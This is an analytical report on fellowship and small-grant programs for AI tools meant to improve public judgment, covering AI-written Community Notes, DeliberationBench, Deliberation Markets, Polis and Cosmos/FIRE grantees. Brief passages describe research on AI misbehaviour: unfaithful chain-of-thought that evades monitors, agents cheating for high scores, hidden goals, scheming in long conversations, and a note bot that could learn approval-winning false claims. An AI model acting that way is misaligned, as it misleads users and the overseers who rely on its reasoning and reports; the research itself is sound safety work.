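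Goldhaber saw several ways for this to fail. AI companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. Advisers might also be sycophantic, when they should act more like doctors, who serve their patients' health and not only their wishes.

Advisers might also disagree about the danger. If everyone believes that racing ahead would be disastrous, each developer prefers to hold back as long as the others do, which game theorists call a stag hunt. If some developers listen to advisers who consider the race safe, they will go ahead, and the cautious ones may feel forced to follow. Goldhaber compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. He therefore wants shared systems that many AI advisers can rely on, such as structured debates and common bodies of knowledge.

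Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked whether anyone could build such advisers without making AI more dangerous. AI systems become superhuman in areas with plenty of data or feedback, such as games, mathematics and coding. They lag in philosophy and long-range strategy, where both are scarce. One way to close the gap is to make AI learn as much from each example as people do, but this would probably make it more capable at everything, perhaps before researchers know how to align it.

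Goldhaber agreed that good judgment would not outpace other abilities by default. Besides more efficient learning, he suggested paying for better data and feedback on hard-to-score reasoning, or building elaborate software around existing models. He said FLF's competition could supply prototypes for this software. He thought the software was less likely than his other options to improve the underlying models directly, which makes it the safest of them, but its benefits may not last. Metaculus estimated that such software put a forecasting system only about nine months ahead of a plain model.

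## What the fellowship's projects delivered

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) hoped that some of its fellows' projects would grow into new organizations. Four of the projects show how far such projects can develop within a year of the fellowship's end: an AI that writes corrections for posts on X, a test of how chatbots change people's opinions, a market that pays for written arguments, and a new version of the opinion-mapping platform Polis.

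Four kinds of evidence help show whether a project like this has worked. A working demo proves that the tool can be built, and having users proves that somebody wants it. A trial can show that people judge better with the tool than without it, and a changed decision shows that the better judgment mattered. A project can have one kind of evidence without the others. For example, a tool may be popular without improving its users' judgment, or do well in a trial but have no users.

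| Project | Working demo | Users | Better judgment in a trial | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written Community Notes | Yes | 700,000 views in about three weeks | Raters like AI notes, but this measures approval | Indirect: people repost less after a note appears |
| DeliberationBench | Yes | Study participants only | Partial: chatbots shift opinion in roughly the direction that group deliberation does | None reported |
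| Deliberation Markets | Yes | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Polis 2.0 | Yes | Over 1,000 survey participants | None reported | None reported |

### How X scores a note

Nathan Young and Robert Gordon's project got the furthest, largely because it joined Community Notes, which already had an audience. Volunteers there propose short corrections to posts on X, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. The Collective Dialogues team used the same bridging principle for its policy clauses, but X infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings instead of asking about age or party.

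X's algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tries to predict every rating with a formula. In its basic form, this is

predicted rating = *μ* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*

where *μ* is the average across all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater is, *h* is how helpful the note is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. The algorithm chooses the values that best reproduce all the ratings at once. Nobody tells it who is on the left or right, but in practice *v* is usually negative for left-leaning raters and positive for right-leaning ones. If a note's ratings depend on the raters' viewpoints, the term *v* × *s* absorbs the difference. Only the support that viewpoint can't explain goes into *h*, and X shows the note if *h* is high enough. In the basic model the cutoff is 0.40.

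Suppose eight left-leaning raters (*v* = −1) and two right-leaning ones (*v* = 1) rate two notes, *μ* is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous (*g* = 0). All eight on the left call the first note helpful and both on the right call it unhelpful, so it averages 0.80. The values that fit are *h* = 0.2 and *s* = −0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. The second note averages 0.75 on each side, which gives *h* = 0.45 and *s* = 0. X would show only the second note, although the first has the higher average.

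The algorithm also pulls every note's *h* toward zero, which changes *h* most when a note has few ratings. If the pull were as strong as two extra ratings that put *h* at zero, and the second note had six ratings split evenly between left and right, its *h* would fall from 0.45 to 0.45 × 6/8 = 0.34, below the cutoff. With 40 ratings, it would fall only to 0.43. A good note that arrives late and attracts few raters may therefore never appear.

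### The first approved AI note

X admitted its first AI writer of Community Notes on September 2, 2025, seven weeks into the fellowship. Nathan Young reports in *World's First AI Community Note* that his and Gordon's bot wrote the first AI note that human raters approved, and that a lead engineer at X credited them with this first. The bot's notes got more than 700,000 views in about three weeks.

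The bot starts when enough users ask for a note on a post. It sends the post to Perplexity, an AI search service, which finds and summarizes relevant articles with citations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model then drafts a note. Because language models often invent web addresses, the bot opens the page the note cites and checks that its text supports the note. Further filters discard notes on jokes and rhetorical posts, notes that mostly agree with the post, and notes that say something did not happen.

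That last filter addresses the bot's persistent tendency to deny events after seeing only a few search results. For example, a bad note on the 2025 rumors that President Trump had died would call them false. Under its instructions, the bot should instead write that Reuters reported him golfing on August 29, and link to the report. This limits the note to what the source supports and leaves the conclusion to the reader.

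Young thanks FLF and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, and doubts that he and Gordon would have done the work without their money. Few grantees in this field have said so plainly that a grant made the difference. But the effect on X's readers was probably small. A month before the fellowship began, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models should both write notes while only people rate them. X then opened the program to the public, and dozens of accounts signed up. If Young and Gordon had not built their bot, someone else would probably have gotten the first approved note soon afterwards.

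### Whether AI notes are better

In the first broad comparison, AI notes did better than human notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers the seven months to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0% of these and 8.9% of human notes. Most notes of both kinds never collect enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human ones.

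These figures somewhat overstate the bots' performance because X limits how much a weak bot can publish. A bot's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its approved notes minus its rejected notes, divided by all its notes that count. A bot with 14 approvals and 4 rejections in 100 notes has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. A bot with a hit rate of 20% may publish 500. X does not apply this test to human writers, whose average includes many people who are not very good at writing notes.

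Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own bot on X, where it published 1,614 notes, and compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. In the raw results, the human notes did better, with X showing 18.0% of them and 13.1% of the bot's. But X sends posts to bots only after enough users have flagged them, so the human note usually came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

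To get around this, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. On X's scale from 0 to 1, centrist raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, even though X labels AI notes as such. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still averaged higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The difference was small, and the share of notes that passed X's cutoff did not differ significantly between AI and human notes.

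The AI notes' advantage over human notes on X also depended on the raters' politics. It was about 0.10 among left-leaning raters as well, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Neither group rated the AI notes lower than human notes, though the reader of Forethought's newsletter had expected both sides to see even a fair AI as biased against them.

The bots' biggest weakness is writing notes on posts that don't need them. R Street found that raters gave this reason for half of their "not helpful" ratings on AI notes. One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

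### X builds its own writer

By the summer of 2026, X's own bot, the Community Writer, was writing more notes than anyone else's bot. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who built it at the company that runs X, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. It has also largely overcome the timing problem. On posts where both it and another writer proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time.

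The number of notes X shows each day grew by 86% in the year after the first AI writer joined. AI probably caused most of this growth, because the volume of human notes stayed roughly level at least until March 2026. Among posts with an approved note in June, 42% had no human proposal, so bots add corrections that people would not have written. Another 30% had no AI proposal, so human writers are still needed.

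More notes should reduce misinformation. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes about doubled the odds that an author would delete a misleading post. This is evidence that notes change decisions, though small ones. The studies looked at Community Notes in general rather than AI notes, but readers have little reason to care who wrote a good correction.

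The weakness is that raters may approve inaccurate notes. X trained the Community Writer on what raters had found helpful, and the bot deletes its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. It is very good at writing notes that people will approve. Raters who can check the sources will mostly approve true notes, and one study of human-written notes on COVID-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate. But a system trained this way could also learn which false claims both sides will accept, and X's scoring would not catch them.

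A false note can also do damage before raters have finished judging it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote about the "No Kings" protests against President Trump. People took screenshots of the note and spread its false claim while raters were still judging it. An editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, could not remember this happening before.

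Indicator, a publication about online deception, raises a further worry in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. It objects that a project meant to give ordinary users power has handed it to a few hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, replied that people clearly value the AI notes. Since then, much of the work has moved from the hobbyists to X. X has released the Community Writer's code and still leaves the rating to volunteers, which is some protection. But Forethought had hoped that organizations with no stake in engagement or profit would build such tools, and X has such a stake.

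The bot was a success for FLF, whose fellows built a useful tool before X did. Within a year, though, X was running a much larger version with far more resources. A funder that wants lasting influence would have to pay for work X won't do, such as independently checking whether approved notes are true.

### DeliberationBench: when is persuasion acceptable?

Chatbots can change people's political opinions, which is sometimes good, such as when someone learns how a tax works and changes their mind about it. Any test for harmful influence needs a standard that people with opposing politics can accept, so it can't depend on which opinion is correct.

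Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose using deliberative polls as the standard for judging how a chatbot changes people's opinions. The organizers of these polls survey a random, representative sample of citizens. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. The change in their answers indicates what the public would think if it had time to consider the matter properly. A chatbot passes if it tends to move opinions in the same direction as the poll did.

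This is appealing because people need only agree on the process. A conservative and a socialist who will never agree on a wealth tax may both accept that a balanced discussion is a fair way to change somebody's mind about it.

The team took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Some were about taxes, benefits, voting or energy, such as whether the government should give every adult $1,000 a month. The rest were about chatbots, such as whether they should seem human. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

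The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move as it had in the deliberative polls. This link was statistically significant for both the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). The control group didn't show it, so answering the survey twice or just using a chatbot doesn't explain it.

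The six models had very similar effects on participants' opinions, even though participants liked some models much more than others. They rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the other models, yet it changed their opinions about as much. A company that relies on user ratings to detect undue influence would probably miss it.

The one exception was that deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by 0.31 points on average, while the chatbots left the gap about the same. Individual opinions even spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations. The averages can still match. For example, if two people start at 4 and 6 on some proposal, a group discussion might move them to 5 and 6, and separate chats with an AI might move them to 3 and 8. The average rises from 5 to 5.5 in both cases, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to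 1 after the discussion and grows to 5 after the chats.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since they expect more of it from chatbots than from political opponents. They did not test this, and the increase in spread was not significantly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07). If the explanation is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes AI advisers will help people agree on dangerous technologies, because an adviser could give each side sound information without bringing them closer to a deal.

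The benchmark has several limits. Deliberative polls have some bias because someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials. They also go out of date, which is why the team left out immigration. A chatbot might do better than a poll by offering a fact the participants never heard, but this would lower its score, so the team does not want companies to train models to match the polls.

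A more important gap is that all six models were ordinary products with no instruction to persuade. The experiment suggests that their influence was mostly benign, but it can't show that the benchmark would expose a manipulative model, so a good score doesn't yet rule out manipulation. Checking whether it would requires including a model built to mislead, much as Finnveden proposed for testing AI advice.

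FLF, the Institute for Humane Studies and a joint program of the Cosmos Institute and FIRE all supported the study, so no single funder can take full credit. The study provides the strongest evidence of the four projects because it was a large randomized experiment with a preregistered plan. An organization, Sophron Research, was founded after the project.

### Deliberation Markets: paying for reasons

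A prediction market pays people for accurate probabilities but not for explaining their reasoning, which wastes information. Suppose three analysts each put the chance of a war at 75%, starting from even odds. If each has separate evidence that triples the odds, the combined odds are 27 to 1, or 96%. If all three read the same report, the right answer is still 75%. The three forecasts are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the analysts' reasons to know which answer is right.

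Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, worked out the theory of a market that would pay for reasons. In their model, *τ* measures how much one expert knows and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much experts' information overlaps. If experts share only probabilities, the expected movement in the log odds can never exceed *τ*/*ρ*, however many experts take part. If they also share reasons, the limit becomes

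*τ* × [1 + (1 − *ρ*) / (1 − (1 − *ρ*)^*α*)]

where *α* measures how quickly new experts run out of new things to say. With *ρ* and *α* both at 0.5, the limit rises from 2*τ* to about 2.7*τ*. With *α* at 1 the two limits are equal, but a group that shares reasons approaches the limit faster.

Someone has to read the participants' reasons, and a language model can do this cheaply. Each participant submits a probability and a written argument. The model reads the argument, identifies what it adds to earlier ones, and estimates a probability itself. It then trades on the participant's behalf until the market price matches its estimate. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 corresponds to a 70% chance.

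The participant's pay depends on how much the argument improved the price, measured with the same kind of logarithmic score that Metaculus uses. If an argument moves the price from 50% to 70% and the market multiplies scores by $100, the participant earns 100 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about $34, if the event happens and loses about $51 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 70%, the expected profit is about $8. A participant who exaggerates and convinces the model that the chance is 90% should expect to lose about $7.

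This alone would not get anyone to write arguments, because explaining takes effort and a model that treats participants as reliable will adopt their probabilities whether or not they explain them. The solution is a binding rule that the model ignores any probability submitted without an argument. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that under this rule, and with high enough payments, participants do best by writing honest arguments as long as they expect others to do the same. The guarantee is weaker for the arguments than for the probabilities, because a participant could support an honest 70% with a false reason that leads to the same number. Paying people partly for how well later participants forecast would close this gap, since a false reason misleads those who build on it.

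All this assumes that the reader updates correctly. A real language model can be swayed by length, confidence or a fluent mistake, and someone with an outside interest may exploit that. A company that wants people to think its AI is safe might accept a loss of $7, or even $7 million, to keep the price high. Other participants could profit by correcting the price, but only if the model recognizes a good correction.

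The same problem is more serious in a variant for questions that never get a clear answer, such as whether a policy worked. In this variant, the market stops at a random moment and pays people according to the model's final probability instead of the outcome. This would make the method far more useful, because many of the most important questions never get a clear answer. But if the model has a persistent bias, the market would pay people to appeal to it.

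*Tell Me Why* contains proofs and simulated curves but no experiment, and describes experimental validation as a natural next step. The fellowship project added a demonstration. The closest later test of its theory is *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), in which three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed a question before answering. Discussion improved their judgment in four kinds of task, including forecasting future events and spotting hidden malicious behavior by a stronger AI. The benefit depended on the models coming from different families. This fits the theory, because different models are more likely to know different things.

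But that experiment had no payments, prices or human participants, so it supports only the general idea that exchanging reasons helps. A test of Deliberation Markets would need to give the same questions to three groups of forecasters: one in the new market, one in an ordinary prediction market and one whose forecasts are averaged. This would not cost much. Since AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on many questions, the trial should also check whether human arguments still add anything to what the model finds by itself.

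### Polis 2.0: mapping opinion on AI

Polis 2.0 updates a platform that governments and OpenAI's grantees had already used. The project surveyed more than 1,000 Americans about AI.

The platform's standard method groups people by their votes. It represents each participant as a row of numbers, with 1 for every statement they agree with, −1 for every one they disagree with and 0 for a pass. The software uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these rows differ most, and plots everyone on a flat map along those directions. It then divides the map into clusters of people who lie close together.

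Polis uses the clusters to look for common ground. One of its measures is roughly the share who agree in each cluster, multiplied together. Suppose one cluster is twice as large as the other. If 90% of the large cluster and 20% of the small one support a ban on some use of AI, the ban has 67% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A rule that 65% of each cluster supports has slightly less support overall but scores 0.42. Like X's formula, this measure stops a large group from winning by numbers alone.

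With a survey of over 1,000 people, the platform is well past the demo stage. The survey measures opinion but doesn't test whether taking part makes anybody's opinion better informed. DeliberationBench suggests one way to test this, which is to give Polis participants questions from an earlier deliberative poll and see whether their answers move in the same direction as the poll participants' answers did. A map of opinion also won't change a decision unless somebody in power acts on it, and relying on that was the main weakness of OpenAI's 2023 grants too.

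### The rest of the cohort

At least one other project, Sylience, became an organization. Others are at an earlier stage. Vaughn Tan looked for schools to pilot his critical-thinking tool, which puts it somewhere between a demo and a product with users. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked for a concrete example of AI that helps people explore the consequences of a decision, and was referred to Deep Future, which has a public website.

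FLF hoped teams would become organizations, but doing so isn't one of the four kinds of evidence. It means a team wants to continue and has found a way to. Young also planned to raise money for an organization, to improve his bot and bring the Community Notes algorithm to other social networks. By then Meta, TikTok and YouTube were adopting similar systems on their own.

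## 2025 to 2026: Small grants for truth-seeking AI

Some of the money for DeliberationBench came from a $1 million fast-grant program that the Cosmos Institute and FIRE announced on May 16, 2025. The program's awards are typically $1,000 to $10,000 for a 90-day prototype, much smaller than FLF's stipends. Part of the $1 million is in computing credits from Prime Intellect, which FIRE describes as a platform for open, decentralized AI development.

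Cosmos modeled its grants on Emergent Ventures, the economist Tyler Cowen's program of quick awards. By 2026, Cosmos promised decisions in about four weeks, up from three. Its founding fellows include Cowen, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Brendan McCord, a former Defense Department technologist who chairs the institute, according to *The Cosmos Institute, whose founding fellows include Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark* (Wiggers, 2024).

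### Free thought against "algorithmic tyranny"

McCord explained the program's purpose in a 2025 Reason essay, *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, written with Greg Lukianoff, who heads FIRE, and Philipp Koralus, who directs a laboratory for human-centered AI at Oxford. The essay describes two futures. In one, which they call "algorithmic tyranny", AI becomes a "shadow censor". Hidden ranking rules bury dissent, companies that fear lawsuits steer their systems away from risky subjects, and flattering answers dull people's judgment until they stop asking questions. In the other, AI raises counterarguments, points out open questions and prompts people to check the sources.

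They base the argument on three principles from the philosopher John Stuart Mill: everyone makes mistakes, ideas improve when strong opponents challenge them, and even true beliefs lose their force if nobody re-examines them. Anyone who filters ideas will therefore sometimes filter out a true one, and the mistake may last because the people who could correct it never see the idea. Their example is a child whose asthma would improve with an off-label drug, one that regulators approved for a different use. An AI search that shows only approved treatments for asthma would hide that drug.

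Constitutional protections limit what governments can censor, but they don't apply to a private company's ranking rules. McCord, Lukianoff and Koralus therefore want competition, with users able to compare models side by side and move their data from one to another, so that no single company sets the limits of debate.

This is a reasonable worry, but the asthma example also shows a gap in the argument. A filter that hides one useful drug probably hides many useless or dangerous ones too, and a parent needs some way to tell which are useful. Competition between models helps if they make different mistakes, but much less if they learned from similar data or if people switch to whichever model agrees with them.

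The case differs a lot from FLF's. The essay presents safety mainly as a cause of the problem, through small "safety-minded" decisions that gradually narrow what people can see. It doesn't mention loss of control of AI, engineered pandemics or any other global catastrophe. It even places fact-checking labels on a spectrum of censorship, although automated fact-checkers are among the tools that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund.

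Cosmos had taken a similar position before it partnered with FIRE. In *Announcing Cosmos Grants*, it said it wanted to steer beyond both "dystopian risks and accelerationist transhumanism". It also said that one reason its grantees need its money is that their projects may sit outside "the dominant paradigms in fields like AI safety".

Cosmos Institute's second concern is human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form their own judgments. Writing took over some of the work of memory, and the printing press took over copying, but people still decided what to think. The institute argues that AI tempts people to hand over that decision too. Since 2026 it has funded projects on this theme through a separate track, without FIRE.

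Neither argument for a grant of a few thousand dollars depends on AI causing a catastrophe. But both overlap with the case for AI safety, because a dictator or an AI with bad goals could easily manipulate a public that believes whatever a chatbot tells it. An opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, listed the program as *Project Grants, AI and Truth-Seeking* and filed it under "AI safety & policy". The funders themselves rarely make the safety argument, though, so counting the whole $1 million as spending on AI safety would be misleading.

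### From 27 grantees to 80

Cosmos and FIRE chose the first 27 projects from hundreds of applications and announced them in August 2025. Cosmos Institute's *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025) lists three things they particularly asked for in the next round: systems like Community Notes that keep human judgment, file formats that resist censorship, and ways to identify text written by AI.

The second announcement covered 20 projects by 24 people, and some of the projects came from Cosmos's general track. The project names run alphabetically from Alexandria to Whitebox Tools and then start again at A, so the first 14 are almost certainly the truth-seeking winners. Of these, only Zaria Jalan's Hydrangea, which labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources, comes close to the funders' wish list. The funders seem to have chosen the applicants they liked best, regardless of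 topic.

The 2026 round, which closed to applications on July 26, was the largest. Of its 80 projects, 33 are on the truth-seeking track, 40 are on the autonomy track and 7 came from a seminar at Oxford. This brings the number of truth-seeking projects across all rounds to 74. At the usual award sizes, their grants would total between $74,000 and $740,000, so Cosmos and FIRE have either made some larger awards or not yet spent the full $1 million.

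### Tools for people and tests of AI

The table sorts the 74 projects by their one-line descriptions in Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* and *announcing 80 new cosmos grantees*. A tool for people helps someone examine an argument, a body of evidence or their own thinking. An evaluation tests how AI models behave or affect their users. Model research examines a model's internal workings or reasoning steps, or tries a new way of training it. Two projects fit none of these categories because they study people's reactions to AI or its effect on Wikipedia.

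| Truth-seeking cohort | Tools for people | Evaluations | Model research | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 27 |
| Second | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 2026 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 33 |
| All | 36 | 25 | 11 | 2 | 74 |

I sorted the projects by one-line descriptions, which give little detail, so perhaps ten could fit in a different category. BotBicker, for example, is a tournament in which language models compete and people judge them. I classed it as an evaluation, but someone could also use it to hear both sides of a question.

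Only about half of the projects are reasoning tools, and most of the others examine AI itself. This fits the rationale, since people can't object to a hidden filter until someone finds it. TruthLens, from the first cohort, compares different models' answers to look for censorship, and the Free Speech Ledger, from 2026, tracks how models treat lawful but contested speech.

Regular public rankings of AI models could also make companies compete on free expression, according to an article in the Ripon Forum, which notes that university presidents often ask FIRE how to improve their places in its rankings. AI companies care about benchmark results, but a company that trains its model to do well on one free-speech test may not change much else.

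Tools for people fell from 26 of the 41 projects in the first two cohorts to 10 of 33 in 2026, when evaluations became the largest group. Some of the drop may be relabeling, since the autonomy track now funds Marginalia and SecondThought, either of which could have counted as a truth-seeking project a year earlier. Marginalia is an interface that leaves generating ideas to the user, and SecondThought flags claims in a shared document for people to question.

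Several evaluations would fit easily into an AI safety program. One 2025 project tests whether AI agents cheat to get a high score, another looks for hidden goals in closed AI systems, and a third, from 2026, studies how long conversations can lead models to scheme. This work is closer to AI safety than the funders' reasons for supporting it. By exposing faults in models, these projects could make AI safer whether or not wiser people will avoid a catastrophe.

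### Replication Radar: predicting a crisis after the fact

Rhea Karty's Replication Radar is meant to detect replication crises in scientific fields earlier. In psychology's crisis, researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the original results, but only after other scientists had spent years building on those results. Cosmos funded the project from the general track, without FIRE.

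The program stores papers as a graph and scores each one for warning signs such as small samples, tight networks of authors, rings of papers that cite one another, sudden bursts of citations, and retractions that later papers don't mention. Karty then ran it on data from before psychology's replication crisis. The funder, Cosmos Institute, reports in *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* that the program detected most of the papers involved.

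This is better evidence than most 90-day projects produce, but it leaves out how many sound papers the program flagged. Suppose 100 papers out of 1,000 are unsound and the program catches 80 of them. If it also flags 90 of the 900 sound papers, 47% of its warnings are correct. If it flags 450 sound papers, only 15% are correct, and scientists would soon ignore it.

Hindsight also weakens the evidence, because Karty built the program long after scientists had learned from the crisis to distrust small samples. Even a test on old data therefore uses warning signs chosen with later knowledge. Predictions about a field that hasn't yet had its crisis would be more convincing. Cosmos names AI research as a strong candidate, because small changes in the setup can change an experiment's result. Karty could publish a list of fragile AI papers now and see which ones fail to replicate.

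### Consider: arguing with a machine

Consider, an AI tool from the Design Bioethics Laboratory at Oxford, is for moral disagreements so sensitive that people avoid discussing them even with those who might agree. A user picks a topic and states an opinion. The AI asks clarifying questions and works with the user to summarize the opinion. The user then chooses how disagreeable the AI should be and argues with it for ten minutes while it takes the opposing side. Afterwards, the AI gives feedback on the user's moral beliefs and on where the two agreed and disagreed.

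The team discussed the platform at a seminar with 16 experts in philosophy, psychology, political science and computer science. The group debated whether encountering disagreement makes people revise their beliefs, and how to stop the tool from replacing conversations between people. The team also noticed that even the experts instinctively tried to beat the AI instead of using it to reflect.

This was useful to learn early, because a tool meant to open people's minds could instead teach them to defend their opinions more skillfully. The team plans to use what it learned in the next version. But the seminar was a design review by 16 experts, so it can't show how the platform affects ordinary users. In a simple trial, people could write the best case for the other side before and after a session, and supporters of that side could judge whether it sounds authentic. Psychologists call this an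 ideological Turing test, and it would measure understanding without assuming that anyone should change their mind.

### TLM-1 and Thought Refractor

TLM-1, by Brandon Duderstadt, is a language model trained on American English written between 1990 and 2019. It predicts both the words of a document and the year it was written, so a researcher can compare how likely a phrase was in 1995 and in 2015, or estimate when an undated text was written. The model can also detect words that change meaning, such as "cell", whose use shifted from biology toward telephones.

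ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, accepted the paper for its main program in 2026. Cosmos and FIRE then funded Duderstadt again, for a model that traces how beliefs and phrases spread online. Acceptance by ACL is a sign of good research, and historians of language may find TLM-1 valuable. Its link to better public judgment is less direct. Somebody would have to use it to show, for instance, that two sides in a debate mean different things by the same word, and both sides would have to care about that difference.

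Thought Refractor converts pasted text into flowcharts, comparison tables, concept maps or timelines rather than a summary, to make the structure of an argument easier to see. Cheng-Wei Hu, who built it, had worked on NotebookLM, Google's AI research assistant. Hu founded a startup called Wondering, whose learning app uses the same method and reached number two on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products.

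A new company is a remarkable result for a grant of about $10,000 or less, though Hu might well have founded one anyway. The Product Hunt ranking shows that people liked the app when it appeared, but not that seeing an argument as a flowchart makes readers more likely to notice a missing step. A neat diagram might even make a weak argument look stronger than it is. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving one group of readers an article with a planted error, giving another group the app's diagrams of it, and counting how many in each group find the error.

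### Looking inside the models

The strongest numerical results from the demonstrations are about AI models. Developers often monitor an AI by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That reasoning can show no sign of a problem even when something else drives the decision, so Giovanni Maria Occhipinti's Whitebox Tools examine a model's internal states.

Occhipinti gave models prompts designed to produce unfaithful reasoning, had another AI label the results, and trained small classifiers called probes to recognize the internal patterns that went with each label. The probes were more than 90% accurate. Adjusting the models' internal activity restored readable reasoning in up to 46% of cases. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted the work for an oral presentation in 2026.

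The 90% figure is hard to judge because Cosmos's summary doesn't say what proportion of the test cases were faithful. If nine in ten were, a program that always answered "faithful" would do just as well. The probes were also trained on unfaithful reasoning that Occhipinti provoked on purpose, so they may miss the kind that arises by itself. Still, this is one of the few grants whose result a safety team could try directly.

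Research on internals can also make models more capable. On the general track, Hunar Batra studied how training changes a model's internal patterns as it reasons, then pushed versions without that training toward those patterns. On hard problems that the models had previously failed, performance rose to 60% for one small model and 46% for another. The risk here is tiny because companies already have much stronger reasoning models. But a funder concerned with differential development would want to ask about this risk, and the published selection criteria don't include it.

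### Measuring stubbornness with the Martingale Score

Tianyi Qiu's grant was for Martingale Training, a way to train AI not to get stuck in its first opinion. The name comes from a rule of probability that nobody should be able to predict from a good reasoner's current belief which way they will change their mind. For example, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely but expects to think it 80% likely tomorrow should say 80% today.

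In He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, Qiu and three others turned this rule into a test. A second AI reads a model's reasoning and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the model believes the claim at each step. The researchers then fit a line through the results:

change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the earlier belief doesn't predict the change. If it is positive, high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, so reasoning pushes the model further toward its earlier view. For example, if a model moves from 70% to 72% on one question and from 30% to 28% on another, the beliefs started 0.4 apart and the changes differ by 0.04, so *M* is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. The score applies to a single step, so even a small one can add up. Over five steps, the same pattern would raise 70% to about 82%.

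The team tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, moral and political opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about which scientific papers to accept. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Telling a model to think critically barely helped, with an overall average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction.

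The forecasting results were more hopeful when two copies of a model debated opposite sides, as none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. This offers some support for the debate arenas that Cosmos and FIRE wanted to fund. On opinions and paper reviews, however, most debate scores were still positive, some clearly so.

A model can get a positive score because it starts out cautious, not because it is stubborn. It might start at 60% on events that happen 80% of the time, then become more confident as it works through the evidence. Its beliefs would move predictably away from 50% and become more accurate. The forecasting results count against this explanation, because higher scores went with worse Brier scores even after the team controlled for the model, the method and the instructions. ChangeMyView has no correct answers to check against, so the high scores there are harder to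 interpret. The team also reports in the limitations section that the link between higher scores and lower accuracy did not hold for paper reviews.

He and colleagues left training models with the score for future work. Qiu's grant was for that work, but no paper on it seems to have appeared yet. It may be difficult, because a model that never updates its beliefs also scores exactly zero, so training on the score alone could produce such a model. The team suggests checking whether training lowers both the Martingale Score and the Brier score.

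Cosmos deserves only part of the credit for the paper, which lists four funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Foresight Institute. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025, which had a submission deadline in May 2025. Cosmos announced Qiu's truth-seeking grant in August, so most of the experiments probably came before the grant.

### Papers, startups and missing comparisons

The Cosmos Institute judges its grants mainly by what grantees do next. Its page on past projects highlights six and lists their outcomes: conference papers, new companies, a fellowship and a win in an OpenAI contest. These are good results for such small awards and sensible measures for a program that wants to find talented people, but they don't measure whether users reason better.

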